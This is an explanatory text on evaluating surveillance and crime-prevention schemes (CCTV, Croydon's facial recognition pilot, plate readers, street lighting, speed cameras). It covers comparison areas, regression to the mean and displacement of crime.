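The comparison assumes that crime would have changed by the same amount in both centres if neither had cameras, even if one has more crime than the other. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check it directly, but earlier years provide indirect evidence. If crime in the two centres rose and fell together for five years before the cameras, it probably would have done so in the sixth year without them. If the yearly number of crimes was already falling by 90 more in the first centre than in the second, that pre-trend could account for the whole estimate.

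"The same amount" can mean the same number of crimes or the same percentage, and the choice matters when the places differ in size. Gill and Spriggs's Home Office study of CCTV evaluated Hawkeye, a scheme that put cameras in 58 car parks. Vehicle crimes there fell from 794 in the year before to 214 in the year after. The study compared this with the vehicle crimes that the British Transport Police recorded across England, which fell from 12,590 to 11,335. Subtracting the raw changes gives −580 − (−1,255) = +675, which would mean that the cameras caused 675 extra crimes. That is impossible, because the car parks had only 214 crimes in total that year. If crime in the car parks had instead fallen by the same percentage as the national count, 10%, they would have had about 715 crimes without cameras, and 214 is 70% fewer than that.

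A fair comparison area is similar to the area with the system in the things that affect crime. For a shopping street near a railway station, that means another shopping street near a station, with the same police force and crime recording rules. It should have no similar system and no new initiative starting at the same time. Evaluators should choose the comparison area before they see the results, because someone choosing from twenty town centres afterwards can usually find one that makes the cameras look effective.

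Gill and Spriggs show how much the choice of comparison area can matter. They reported ratios in which 1 means that crime changed by the same percentage in both areas and a number above 1 means that the area with cameras did better. For one housing estate, the ratio was 1.03 against a selected comparison area and 0.90 against the whole police division, so the cameras looked slightly helpful in the first comparison and slightly harmful in the second. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. They found that the division was sometimes the better comparison because its earlier crime trend was closer to that of the area with cameras.

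### What comparison areas did to the British CCTV results

Gill and Spriggs studied 13 schemes. Crime fell in six of the areas and rose in the other seven, by between 0.3% and 73%. Anyone relying on a before-and-after comparison would have judged six schemes successes and seven failures.

The results looked different when set against comparison areas. The study's summary counts six schemes with a relatively substantial fall in crime compared with elsewhere, but the detailed results show that in one of the six areas where crime fell, a city centre, it fell less than in the comparison area. Only two of the falls were statistically significant. One was in the Hawkeye scheme, and the other was a 28% drop in a scheme on the outskirts of a city, though the cameras may not have caused it.

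About six months before workers put up the camera poles, recorded crime jumped across the whole police division as new Home Office counting rules came in. It began to fall three months before the poles went up, then fell much faster in the area with cameras than elsewhere. Crime in that area ended roughly where its earlier downward trend would have taken it. Better street lighting also arrived in November 2002, about when crime dropped. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of changes that influenced both areas equally, as the new counting rules may have, but not the effect of a confounder like the lights.

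The rises in crime in seven areas were equally weak evidence against cameras. In two of those areas, crime rose no faster than in the comparison area, and elsewhere people may simply have reported more of it.

Gill and Spriggs then averaged the schemes' results, leaving out Hawkeye because it dealt only with vehicle crime. The mean ratio was 1.02, with a margin of error of 0.14, and they judged that the results varied as one would expect if CCTV had no effect. The comparisons were far from ideal, since only seven of the 13 schemes had a suitable comparison area and most of the others had to use the surrounding police division. Still, five of the six apparent successes were weak evidence for cameras, which is a good reason to be cautious about Croydon.

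### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at the north and south ends of Croydon's high street. The force had used vans in earlier deployments. Staff monitored the pictures remotely, and officers on the street responded to alerts. The cameras ran only during operations, each with a new watchlist.

The pilot's figures for finding wanted people are impressive. Over 24 operations, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, and the force reports 173 arrests and one false alert. Those arrested included people wanted for kidnap and rape, and a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years.

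The force also has a plausible argument that these arrests made Croydon safer. About 61% of the offences behind the arrests had taken place in Croydon, so at least some of the people removed were a local problem. In the first three months, a third of the arrests were for violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*. Over the full six months, such offences fell by 21%, the biggest reduction the force reported. This match between the offenders arrested and the crimes that fell is what we would expect if the arrests were reducing crime.

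This match would be stronger evidence if the force had published the number of offences. If the area had 150 such offences in the earlier period, a 21% fall would be just within the range that chance could produce. Chance also tends to account for part of the fall in the category that fell most, because whoever writes the announcement can choose that category after seeing the results.

A more serious problem is that the cameras were rarely on. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests come to about 101 hours, or a little over four hours per operation. That is 2.3% of the 4,368 hours in the six months. Police presumably chose busy hours, so suppose that crime was normally three times as frequent in those hours as in an average hour. About 7% of the area's crime would then have happened while the cameras were on, and preventing all of it would have reduced the total by only 7%. To account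 for the whole 10.5% fall, the cameras would also have had to prevent many crimes while they were off.

The cameras might have reduced crime outside operating hours by deterring people. Lamppost cameras are less conspicuous than a van, and a thief may not know whether they are on. But the officers on the street during an operation are a clue, and the software raises an alert only for people on the watchlist, so a shoplifter whom nobody is looking for has little to fear from it. If the cameras deterred people outside operating hours, the fall should be largest close to the two camera sites and among offences that wanted people tend to commit. It should probably also be larger in the days just after an operation than two weeks later. A fall of the same size every day and throughout the area would suggest another cause.

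Arrests could also have prevented crime while the cameras were off. Suppose the area had 4,000 recorded crimes in the earlier six months, so that a 10.5% fall is 420 crimes. Suppose also that a third of the 173 arrests put somebody in custody, and that those people missed three months of the pilot on average. Their absence would explain the whole fall only if each would otherwise have committed about seven crimes in the area in those three months. A prolific shoplifter could easily do that, but it seems less likely for most of the people arrested for breaching court-imposed conditions (37 arrests).

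If arrests were the main cause, the benefit should have grown as more offenders went into custody, but the reported reduction in crime shrank slightly. After three months and 13 deployments, the Metropolitan Police said the pilot had helped to cut crime by 12% in Fairfield Ward, the electoral district that contains the town centre. By six months the figure was 10.5%. If both numbers cover the same area, and the two halves of the earlier period had similar amounts of crime, the fall in the second three months was only about 9%. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but the figures do not suggest that the effect was growing.

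Police also used facial recognition in Croydon the year before. By the time of the three-month announcement, deployments there had led to 249 arrests since the start of 2024, and the pilot accounted for a little over 100 of them. Most of the rest must have come from vans. The comparison is therefore between fixed cameras and occasional vans, so the technology's full effect could be larger than the year-on-year change.

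Neither announcement gives a crime figure for anywhere else. If crime in similar London town centres rose by 2% over the same months, Croydon's result would amount to a 12% reduction relative to them. If crime there fell by 5%, the reduction would be 6%, and if it fell by 10.5%, there would be none. If it fell by 15%, Croydon would have had about 5% more crime than expected.

This comparison would take little work because the Metropolitan Police already publishes monthly crime counts for each ward. An analyst could choose several outer London shopping centres where crime had followed Croydon's for some years and see how it changed there. The main complication is that facial recognition vans operate across London. The force says that fixed cameras free up vans for use elsewhere, so some of the comparison centres may have received the vans that Croydon no longer needed. If the vans reduce crime,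 that would make the pilot look less effective than it was, and the analyst would need the dates and places of all deployments to allow for it.

The force promised an evaluation in its three-month announcement. *England* (2026), an article from the civil liberties group Statewatch, says the full evaluation was still unpublished after the six-month results came out. The force told Statewatch that information on the pilot would appear in its annual report on facial recognition, due around October 2026. As of early December, that report does not seem to be public. The main evidence in the previous report was arrests, and the Metropolitan Police presented it in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) with a count of 962 arrests over about a year.

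The force decided to expand the pilot before any comparison had been made. Three months into the pilot, it said it had no plans to extend it to other areas. By June 2026, it intended to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

### Supporters and critics make the same mistake

Comparisons with the previous year mislead both supporters and opponents of license plate readers. San Francisco is an example among supporters. When Mayor London Breed announced the first 100 of 400 planned readers, the city said that arrests made with them were helping to sustain a fall in crime, with property crime 33% lower than the year before.

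Much of the decline in car crime began before San Francisco had any of these plate readers. *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026), by the local advocacy group GrowSF, dates the sharp fall in car break-ins to September 2023, when the city launched an operation against organised crews and the people who bought their stolen goods. In a statement on the operation's early results, the City of San Francisco quoted the police chief as still hoping to add plate readers.

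GrowSF compares the fall in thefts from vehicles in San Francisco between 2022 and 2025, which was 78%, with the 37% fall across California. If the city had followed the state, it would have had 63 thefts in 2025 for every 100 in 2022. It had 22, which is 65% fewer. Something local probably made a large difference. But the calculation measures the combined effect of everything that changed in San Francisco and not in the rest of the state, including the crackdown, decoy cars, drones and plate readers. GrowSF gives most of the credit to enforcement and some to cameras and drones, but doesn't estimate the effect of either separately.

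Critics of plate readers in Denver used a year-on-year comparison to argue against them. The city installed more than 100 Flock cameras in May 2024 and shut them down when the contract expired at the end of March 2026. Thieves took 439 cars in April 2025, with the cameras on, and 312 in April 2026, with them off, according to Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026). A city councillor who had voted against the cameras said she was not surprised that car theft had not risen without them.

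But car theft was falling throughout Colorado. The state had 521 fewer thefts in April 2026 than a year earlier, a fall of 39%, which implies that the total went from about 1,336 to 815. Outside Denver, thefts fell 44%, from about 897 to 503. If Denver's thefts had also fallen 44%, the city would have had about 246 instead of 312. Contrary to the critics' conclusion, this simple difference-in-differences suggests that car theft in Denver was 27% higher than it would have been with the readers on.

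That estimate deserves little confidence too. It rests on one month, and Denver may have been lagging behind the state before the shutdown. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) reported in late June that car theft in Denver was down 28% for the year so far, while Kiowa County Press' *Colorado auto theft down 35 percent at midyear* (2026) gives a 35% fall for the state over the first half of the year. Denver's readers were on for about half of that time, yet theft there fell by almost the same percentage over the whole period as in April alone. If turning the readers off had quickly caused a large increase in theft, April should have shown a smaller fall than the months before it. A slow effect is still possible, since thieves may not have known that the cameras were off, and anyone jailed with the readers' help was still in jail.

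Colorado Politics (2026) reports that Denver's police, too, have long maintained that licence plate readers contributed to the fall in car theft, citing more than 400 recovered cars. But thefts in the Denver area began to fall in 2023, a year before the readers arrived. Also in 2023, a new state law removed a value threshold below which prosecutors could charge car theft only as a misdemeanour, and Denver police began letting owners share the GPS location of their stolen cars, according to Axios' *Reported car thefts plummet in Denver* (2025).

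Atlanta has more than 5,000 Flock cameras after an eightfold increase. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* (2026) uses clearance rates to argue that the cameras have not helped police solve crimes. Police cleared 9.9% of car thefts in 2021 and 10.2% in 2025. The homicide clearance rate was 48% in 2025, the lowest in those five years.

The car theft figures depend heavily on the starting year. The clearance rate was only 3.9% in 2024, so a supporter of the cameras could say that it more than doubled in a year. Neither comparison separates the effect of the cameras from that of a wave of thefts that exploited a weakness in Kia cars. The wave pushed the number of thefts up steeply and later subsided. If police solve 300 thefts a year and the number of thefts doubles from 3,000 to 6,000, the clearance rate drops from 10% to 5% even though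 police solve as many as before. Atlanta's figures are evidence against any claim that thousands of cameras will visibly raise the clearance rate regardless of other changes, but they can't show whether Atlanta would have solved even fewer crimes without the cameras. An evaluator would need to compare Atlanta with cities that had the same wave of Kia thefts but few plate readers. Studies covering many police agencies come closer to making that comparison.

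## Regression to the mean

Police and councils usually install monitoring systems where crime has recently been high. A high crime count is partly due to chance, so it tends to fall the next year with or without a new system. This tendency is called regression to the mean. Francis Galton discovered it in the nineteenth century when he compared the heights of parents and children and found that very tall parents tended to have children who were tall, but closer to average.

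### How large a fall to expect

A street's yearly crime count has two parts. One is the street's underlying level, which depends on lasting features such as its bars and car parks. The other is chance, which averages zero and starts afresh each year. Across a group of similar streets, let V be the variance of the underlying levels (a measure of how widely they differ) and N the variance of the chance part. Only the underlying level carries over, so the correlation between one year's counts and the next year's is

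ρ = V / (V + N)

Suppose that these streets average μ crimes a year and that one of them had y, which is y − μ above average. Among streets with such a count, lasting differences account on average for a share ρ of the excess. Chance accounts for the rest, and that part averages zero the following year. Therefore

expected next count = μ + ρ(y − μ)

If the average is 40, the correlation is 0.5 and a city chooses a street that had 60 crimes, the expected next count is 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 50. That is a fall of 17% with nothing done. As a proportion of the original count, the fall is

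expected fall = (1 − ρ) × (1 − μ/y)

The fall is larger when the chosen place is further above average and when the correlation between one year's count and the next (ρ) is lower. As a proportion of the first count, the fall can never exceed 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.9, the same street would drop only from 60 to 58, or 3%. Correlations tend to be lower for small areas and rare crimes, because chance has a larger proportional effect on small counts.

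Evaluations of AI monitoring systems are highly prone to this effect. Cities put gunshot sensors where shootings are most frequent, and the Metropolitan Police chose Croydon because it was a crime hot spot. Patrol-planning software makes the same kind of selection every day, sending officers where crime has recently been highest and would tend to fall even without the patrols.

A comparison area does not solve the problem if it started with less crime. Suppose an evaluator compares the street that had 60 crimes with a quieter one that had 30. Without any intervention, the first should fall to 50 and the second should rise to 35. Difference-in-differences then gives an apparent effect of −10 − 5 = −15 crimes. Crime on the chosen street appears 29% lower than if it had followed the comparison street's trend.

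### The dispute over street lighting

Criminologists and statisticians have argued about this problem most fully over street lighting. In *Effects of Improved Street Lighting on Crime*, Welsh and Farrington (2008) pooled 13 American and British studies that counted crimes before and after brighter lighting was installed, both in the area that received it and in a comparison area. They estimated that the lighting reduced crime by 21%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 32%.

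The statistician Paul Marchant had already objected to an earlier version of the review, which the Home Office published in 2002. In *Failing To Measure Any Effect Of Increased Lighting On Crime*, he argued that the method understated how much crime counts vary and ignored regression to the mean.

The original analysis treated crimes as independent events, which would make the variance of a crime count equal to its mean (Poisson variation). But one burglar can commit thirty burglaries, so real counts vary more. Marchant calculated that the variance averaged 15 times the mean in the 13 comparison areas. Welsh and Farrington first estimated that it was two to four times the mean, and in 2008 used an equation that gives about 1.6 times for an area of typical size.

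Whether the result is statistically significant depends on the factor by which the variance is multiplied. Marchant's reconstruction of the 2002 result gives a fall of 18%, with an interval from 13% to 22%. If the variance in every study were four times as large, the interval would run from 8% to 27%, and if it were 15 times as large, from a fall of 34% to a rise of about 2%.

A factor of fifteen is probably too high for this purpose, because it measures how much crime changed in the comparison areas, including changes that the lit areas shared and that the comparison therefore removes. New Orleans contributed a factor of 47, although night-time crime there fell by similar amounts in both areas. If chance made the comparisons that noisy, the 13 results should have differed from one another far more than they did. Their scatter was only about five times what independent crimes would produce.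 An analysis that widened the intervals to match this scatter still found a significant fall of 18%, so Welsh and Farrington have the better case on this point.

Marchant's second objection is harder to answer, because wider intervals do not correct a bias. The lighting usually went to the area with more crime, so regression to the mean would consistently favour lighting without adding to the scatter between studies. To show this in real data, Marchant split 124 areas by whether their burglary rate was above or below the mean in the first year. By the next year, burglaries had fallen by an average of 71 in the high group and risen by 6 in the low group. Someone who had installed lights in the high group could have attributed the whole difference to them.

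Farrington tested the size of regression to the mean on police data and concluded that it could reduce crime by about 4% a year, far less than 21%. Marchant replied that the test used large police areas, whose crime rates are highly correlated from year to year, and grouped them into bands in a way that hides the effect. Marchant makes the same objection in *Shining a light on evidence-based policy*, arguing that the problem is worst in small areas, where the correlation is likely to be weak.

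The formula supports Marchant here. For a lit area that starts 50% above average, regression to the mean produces a fall of 3% if the correlation is 0.9, but 17% if it is 0.5. Farrington's 4% is plausible for a whole police district but could be much too low for a housing estate. There is little evidence on the correlation in such small areas. In Bristol, one half-year's crime count did not help to predict the next, but the test covered only nine half-years.

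Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain everything, however. In Stoke-on-Trent, residents of the newly lit streets reported 43% less crime, compared with 2% less in the comparison area. Even if the correlation between crime levels before and after were only 0.5, the lit streets would have had to start with about seven times the average level of crime for regression alone to cause a 43% fall.

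Brighter lights should mainly prevent crime at night, but daytime crime fell as much. Welsh and Farrington suggest that the lights increased residents' pride in their area, and that this discouraged crime at all hours. Marchant points out that regression to the mean would also reduce crime at all hours. The fall in daytime crime fits either explanation. The four American studies that counted only night-time crime found practically no effect.

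The estimated effect also depended on the baseline. In a Birmingham market, the estimated reduction in thefts was 74% when the baseline included 1982 and 54% when it did not. Police had been unusually active in the comparison markets in 1982 and may have driven thieves to the market that later got the lights.

Welsh and Farrington list selection and regression to the mean as the main problems with this kind of study. Marchant's later study, *Have new street lighting schemes reduced crime in London?*, reduced both problems by following 32 areas for longer, using seven years of recorded crime. Six of the areas were replacing their street lights. Marchant estimated that a complete programme reduced crime by 2%, with an interval from a 13% fall to an 11% rise. So 21% is probably too high an estimate of lighting's effect on crime. Marchant's result does not refute the earlier studies, though,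 because a borough's total crime is a blunt measure and many of the new lights replaced working ones.

### Burglary projects and official targets

Politicians and officials can benefit from regression to the mean without intending to. In *Things can only get better*, Hope repeats a warning from the American social scientist Donald Campbell that administrators who have promised success before the evidence is available do best to pick "the very worst year, and the very worst social unit", because the average case can then only improve.

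Hope saw an example of regression to the mean in the British government's 2004 target of cutting crime by 15%, and by more in high-crime areas. The Home Office looked for above-average reductions in the 40 highest-crime areas. Crime in those areas would tend to fall by more than average anyway, while other areas moved up to take their places, so the gap between the worst areas and the rest would stay as wide as before.

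Hope had also evaluated local projects in the Home Office's Reducing Burglary Initiative. The Home Office judged these projects by comparing each project area with the rest of its police unit. Hope's team instead modelled each area's burglary trend over time and estimated how much the project had changed it.

| Project | Burglary in project area | Burglary in rest of police unit | Gap between the two | Hope's estimate of the project's effect |
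|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | −47% | −25% | −22 points | −37% |
| C7 | +14% | +5% | +9 points | +39% |

These figures show how much an estimate can depend on what the evaluator expects to happen without the project, although they do not isolate regression to the mean. The simple comparison made A3 look less helpful, and C7 less harmful, than Hope's model did. Hope's model estimated that C7 raised burglary by 39%, which is unlikely because the project mainly secured homes to prevent repeat burglaries. The estimate probably includes the effect of some other local change.

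The Home Office chose only one of the projects Hope's team had studied, A3, to write up as an example for others. Regression to the mean also applies to a project chosen for its results. An outstanding result is usually due partly to luck, so other towns that copy the project should expect a smaller benefit.

### How speed-camera researchers corrected the bias

Road-safety researchers have measured regression to the mean more thoroughly than criminologists. British authorities chose many speed-camera sites because of recent crashes, so the same problem arose. The standard remedy is the empirical Bayes correction, which estimates a site's underlying level as a weighted average of its own count and the average for similar sites:

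estimate = w × μ + (1 − w) × y, where w = k / (k + μ)

The shape parameter k describes the spread of true rates among similar sites. The usual model assumes that these rates follow a skewed gamma distribution with mean μ and variance μ²/k, and that chance adds Poisson variation to the observed counts. When k is large, the sites have similar true rates, so an unusual count is probably due to chance and the group average gets more weight in the estimate.

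Under these assumptions, w equals 1 − ρ, so this correction is equivalent to the earlier formula. For the street with 60 crimes, a correlation of 0.5 means that lasting differences and chance each have a variance of 40. Then k = 40² / 40 = 40 and w = 40 / (40 + 40) = 0.5, which gives an estimate of 50. If the street has 45 crimes in the year after it gets cameras, that is a 25% fall from the recorded 60 but only a 10% fall from the corrected 50.

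In *Costing lives or saving lives* (2004), Mountain, Hirst and Maher applied this correction to 62 fixed cameras on British roads with a 30 mph limit. They predicted the average for similar sites from the type of road, the traffic and the number of junctions. Within 500 metres of the cameras, fatal and serious accidents fell by 34%. Regression to the mean accounted for 18 percentage points of this fall, the national trend for 5 and the cameras for 11. The interval for the cameras' effect ran from a fall of 26% to a rise of 9%. For all injury accidents, which fell by 26%, regression to the mean accounted for only 5 points.

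The difference comes from the weights. Mountain and colleagues used a k of 1.9 for injury accidents on one common type of road. With that k, the average would get a weight of 11% at a site with 16 expected accidents. If the same k held for fatal and serious accidents, the average would get a weight of 49% at a site with two expected. The outcomes that matter most to the public are usually the rarest, and therefore the most prone to this bias.

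Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, reviewed a national evaluation of more than 4,000 sites. The period used to choose a site often overlapped with the baseline, and the results could be corrected for regression to the mean at 216 urban sites. Statisticians at Newcastle University also corrected the results for camera vans in two English regions (York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership, *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews*, 2025).

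| Cameras | Harm measured | Apparent fall | Corrected fall | Share removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 mobile sites, Northumbria | Casualties | 32% | 7% | 78% | York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership |
| 22 mobile sites, North Yorkshire | Casualties | 28% | 20% | 29% | York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership |
| 62 fixed sites, UK | Fatal and serious accidents | 34% | 11% | 68% | Mountain and colleagues |
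| 164 mobile urban sites | Fatal and serious collisions | 52% | 18% | 66% | Allsop |
| 52 fixed urban sites | Fatal and serious collisions | 39% | 24% | 40% | Allsop |

In the first three rows, the correction removes both the general trend and regression to the mean. In Allsop's two rows, the apparent fall is already adjusted for the trend, so the correction removes only regression to the mean.

Allsop also checked the bias without a model, using figures from several local camera partnerships for the three years before the baseline. After allowing for the national decline, the baseline period should have had about 681 deaths, serious injuries or collisions causing them, but it had 910, so about a quarter of the baseline was a temporary excess. Allsop still judged that fixed urban cameras reduced deaths and serious injuries by 35% to 40%, and mobile ones by 15% to 30%, so the benefit was probably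 real even though the bias had exaggerated it.

Official figures have often omitted the correction for regression to the mean. Transport Scotland, for example, acknowledged that its annual bulletins on more than 400 camera sites had compared a three-year baseline with later years without adjusting for this effect or for trend.

### Remedies and their limits

A longer baseline averages out more of the luck. With n years of data, the weight on the group average falls to k / (k + nμ). If the street in the example had averaged 60 crimes over five years, the weight would be 40/240, and the expected count would be about 57. Regression to the mean would then cause a fall of only 6%.

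The Newcastle statisticians had data for the five years before and the five years after cameras were introduced at 49 sites in North Yorkshire. Casualties fell by 130, from 339 to 209, and the statisticians attributed about 120 of that fall to the cameras. Regression to the mean was a minor problem over such long periods. But at many sites the later years included the pandemic, when there was less traffic, and a trend estimated from earlier years could not account for that. The true effect of the cameras may well be smaller than the estimate.

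Evaluators can also leave the years that led to a site's selection out of the baseline. TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts* describes how an analyst named Finney did this by combining crash rates from before the selection period with those from between selection and installation. Finney concluded that regression to the mean explained the entire fall in deaths and serious injuries at mobile camera sites, a stronger conclusion than Allsop's. But if a site had become permanently more dangerous, perhaps because a new road brought more traffic, leaving out the selection period discards some evidence of that change and makes the cameras look less effective.

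Choosing randomly among eligible sites prevents this bias, because sites with and without the system should move back toward the mean equally on average. In a small trial, one group may still start higher by chance, so the analysis should adjust for starting counts. The city also has to accept that its worst street may not get the system.

A model can correct for regression to the mean only if it uses the right group average. Mountain and colleagues took theirs from ordinary roads with similar traffic. Allsop objected that engineers had chosen the camera sites partly for a history of speed-related crashes, so the true average number of crashes at those sites was probably higher than on ordinary roads. If so, the correction attributed too much of the fall in crashes to regression to the mean.

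The standard correction may be too small for crime counts because it assumes that chance variation is only Poisson. Suppose the chance variance in the example is 160 rather than 40, and the variance from lasting differences is still 40. The correlation drops to 0.2, and the expected next count is 44. An analyst who assumed Poisson variation would attribute the extra 120 to lasting differences and expect 56. A count of 45 after installation would then look like a 20% improvement, although it is slightly above the 44 expected without the cameras. It is safer to estimate the correlation directly from several years of counts in similar places without the system.

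Comparing a street that has cameras with one that had the same number of crimes last year can still mislead, because the two streets may have different usual levels of crime. Suppose both streets had 60 crimes last year, but the street with cameras is in a district where streets average 55 and the comparison street is in one where they average 30. With a correlation of 0.5 and no effect from the cameras, the first should fall to 57.5 and the second to 45. The cameras would appear to have caused 12.5 extra crimes. If the street in the quieter district had the cameras instead, they would appear to have prevented 12.5 crimes.

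Regression to the mean may help explain the implausible Chicago result that areas with gunshot sensors had more shootings than their matched comparison streets. The sensors went to the most violent districts, so comparison streets with as many past shootings would mostly have come from calmer districts, where shootings would have tended to fall more afterwards. Matching on several years of counts, and on the usual level of crime in the surrounding district, reduces the risk of this error.

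## Displacement and diffusion of benefits

A comparison street with a suitable level of crime can still give misleading results if the monitoring system changes crime there too. The streets next to a monitored area are often the most similar ones available, but they are also where a thief avoiding the cameras is most likely to go.

Displacement means that crime prevented in one place, time or form occurs in another instead. Criminologists usually distinguish six forms.

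| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | A thief breaks into cars two streets beyond the cameras |
| Time | A shoplifter waits until the facial recognition van has left |
| Target | A burglar switches from shops with cameras to homes without them |
| Method | A burglar goes in through the front door because a camera covers the back alley |
| Offence | A street robber turns to online fraud |
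| Offender | A new drug dealer takes over the corner after police arrest the old one |

Displacement can still leave people safer. If a street robber turns to shoplifting, the number of crimes may stay the same, but fewer people get hurt.

Diffusion of benefits is the opposite of displacement: a reduction in crime that spreads beyond the places, times or offences the system covers. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes how it might happen. Offenders may not know where the extra risk ends, and may overestimate the extent to which crime in the district is no longer worth the effort. Arrests can also spread the benefit, because an imprisoned burglar can't break into houses outside the area the system covers either.

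### Why the street next door is a poor comparison

Suppose that two neighbouring shopping streets each have 200 thefts a year, and that both would stay at 200 without cameras. Cameras in the first street cut its thefts to 150, but 20 of those 50 thefts move to the second street, which then has 220. The two streets together have 30 fewer thefts. An evaluator who uses the second street as the comparison area calculates −50 − 20 = −70, which is more than double the true reduction. The 20 displaced thefts should reduce the estimated benefit, but this comparison adds them to it. If all 50 thefts had moved, the evaluator would estimate a reduction of 100 thefts even though the cameras had prevented none.

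Diffusion, by contrast, makes the comparison understate the cameras' effect. If thefts fall by 50 in the street with cameras, and from 200 to 180 in the next street because thieves avoid the whole neighbourhood, the cameras have prevented 70 thefts, but the comparison gives a reduction of only 50 − 20 = 30.

A measure in the comparison area can also push crime into the area with cameras. In one of the town centres that Gill and Spriggs studied, shoplifting rose from 80 offences to 90 in the area with cameras and fell from 129 to 64 in the comparison area. Relative to the comparison area, the cameras appeared to have more than doubled shoplifting. Gill and Spriggs thought it more likely that a new radio link between shops in the comparison area had driven shoplifters into the area with cameras.

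### Target, buffer and control areas

To separate these effects, evaluators define three areas. The target area has the system. The buffer area, usually a ring around the target, is where crime might plausibly move or the benefit might spread. The control area is similar to the target but far enough away that the system does not affect it.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, a guide for police analysts, sets three conditions for the buffer. There must be a reason to expect crime to move there, it must be a suitable size, and no other initiative should be affecting it. Size matters because a small buffer may miss crimes that moved further, while normal variation in a large one can hide them. If 50 thefts move into a buffer that normally has 200, the count rises by 25%, which is more than chance usually produces. If they move into one that normally has 5,000,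 the count rises by 1%, and chance alone could change it by nearly 200 in either direction. The guide suggests trying more than one size.

The weighted displacement quotient compares what happened in the buffer with what happened in the target, after allowing for the trend in the control area. With T, B and C for the crime counts in the target, buffer and control areas, the formula in Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* is

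quotient = (B after / C after − B before / C before) ÷ (T after / C after − T before / C before)

Suppose that crime falls from 200 to 150 in the target area and rises from 300 to 310 in the buffer, while the control area stays at 1,000. Then

quotient = (0.31 − 0.30) ÷ (0.15 − 0.20) = 0.01 ÷ (−0.05) = −0.2

Crime fell by 50 offenses in the target area and rose by 10 in the buffer, so displacement offset a fifth of the reduction. The total net effect, which adds the changes in the two areas, is 40 fewer crimes.

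| Quotient | Meaning, if crime fell in the target relative to the control |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | The buffer benefited more than the target |
| Between 0 and 1 | Some benefit spread to the buffer |
| 0 | No displacement or diffusion on balance |
| Between −1 and 0 | Displacement cancelled part of the gain |
| −1 | Displacement cancelled all of it |
| Below −1 | The buffer lost more than the target gained |

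The condition at the top of the second column is essential. If crime had instead risen from 200 to 210 in the target area and from 300 to 310 in the buffer, the quotient would be +1, which looks like strong diffusion even though crime rose in both places.

The quotient also depends heavily on the control area. If crime there had fallen from 1,000 to 900, the expected counts without the system would have been 180 in the target and 270 in the buffer. The target's 150 crimes would then be 30 fewer than expected and the buffer's 310 would be 40 more, for a quotient of −1.33. This would mean that the system had done more harm than good, even though the counts in the target and buffer had not changed.

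The quotient also comes without a margin of error, and chance alone can easily make two yearly counts of about 300 differ by almost 50. The rise of 10 in the example is therefore compatible with displacement of the entire gain, and also with a substantial diffusion of benefits. A quotient near zero can also occur when displacement and diffusion happen together. Bowers and colleagues point out that crime may move out of the target area in one direction while the benefit spreads in another, and an average over the whole ring would show neither.

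### What evaluations of cameras and patrols found

The 2019 review of CCTV by Piza and three co-authors is the broadest evidence on cameras. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Systematic Reviews of Video Surveillance in Public Places* reports displacement in 6 of 50 studies and diffusion in 15, which leaves at least 29 with no clear sign of either. Most of the seven randomised or natural experiments in a 2017 review also found neither. La Vigne, who evaluated public cameras in Baltimore, Chicago and Washington for the Urban Institute, found no evidence of displacement where cameras were concentrated and trained staff monitored them routinely.

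Gill and Spriggs looked for displacement around the British schemes where total crime or a particular offence had fallen. They used rings a third of a mile wide and, where the data were precise enough, also compared places within 100 metres of a camera with the rest of the target area.

| Scheme and offence | In the target or near the cameras | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| City outskirts, all relevant crime | −428 (−28%) | First ring −569 (−9%), second ring +302 (+7%) |
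| Northern Estate, burglary | −13 (−47%) | First ring +13 (+11%) |
| Eastcap Estate, vehicle crime | −23 (−38%) | Rest of the estate +15 (+94%) |
| Borough Town, all relevant crime | −44 (−25%) | Rest of the target area +46 (+29%) |

Other crime reduction projects were running in both rings around the first scheme, and they explain its apparent diffusion close by and displacement further out better than the cameras do. The number of crimes fell by more in the first ring than in the area with cameras, and the cameras are unlikely to have prevented more crime outside their view than within it.

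Burglaries on the Northern Estate fell by 13, while burglaries in the nearest of three rings around it rose by 13. Gill and Spriggs attributed the rise to the cameras. They may be right, but that ring had about 120 burglaries a year, so a rise of 13 could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on the size of the buffer around the estate. Burglaries fell by 32 in the third ring and by 17 across all three, so someone who used the whole mile-wide buffer would have reported diffusion of benefits instead of displacement.

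The Eastcap result is more convincing. Vehicle crime in the parts of the estate away from the cameras rose from about 16 offences to 31, slightly more than chance would usually produce, and thieves could see that these parts had no coverage. The increase offset about two-thirds of the reduction near the cameras. An ordinary buffer zone around the estate would have missed it, because it happened inside the target area. Most other schemes had fewer gaps between cameras, or lacked crime locations precise enough to check for this kind of displacement.

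These schemes provide little evidence about how often successful cameras displace crime. Most of them had not measurably reduced crime, so little crime could have moved elsewhere. The only clear success was Hawkeye, the car park scheme, but the crime data lacked the locations needed to test it for displacement.

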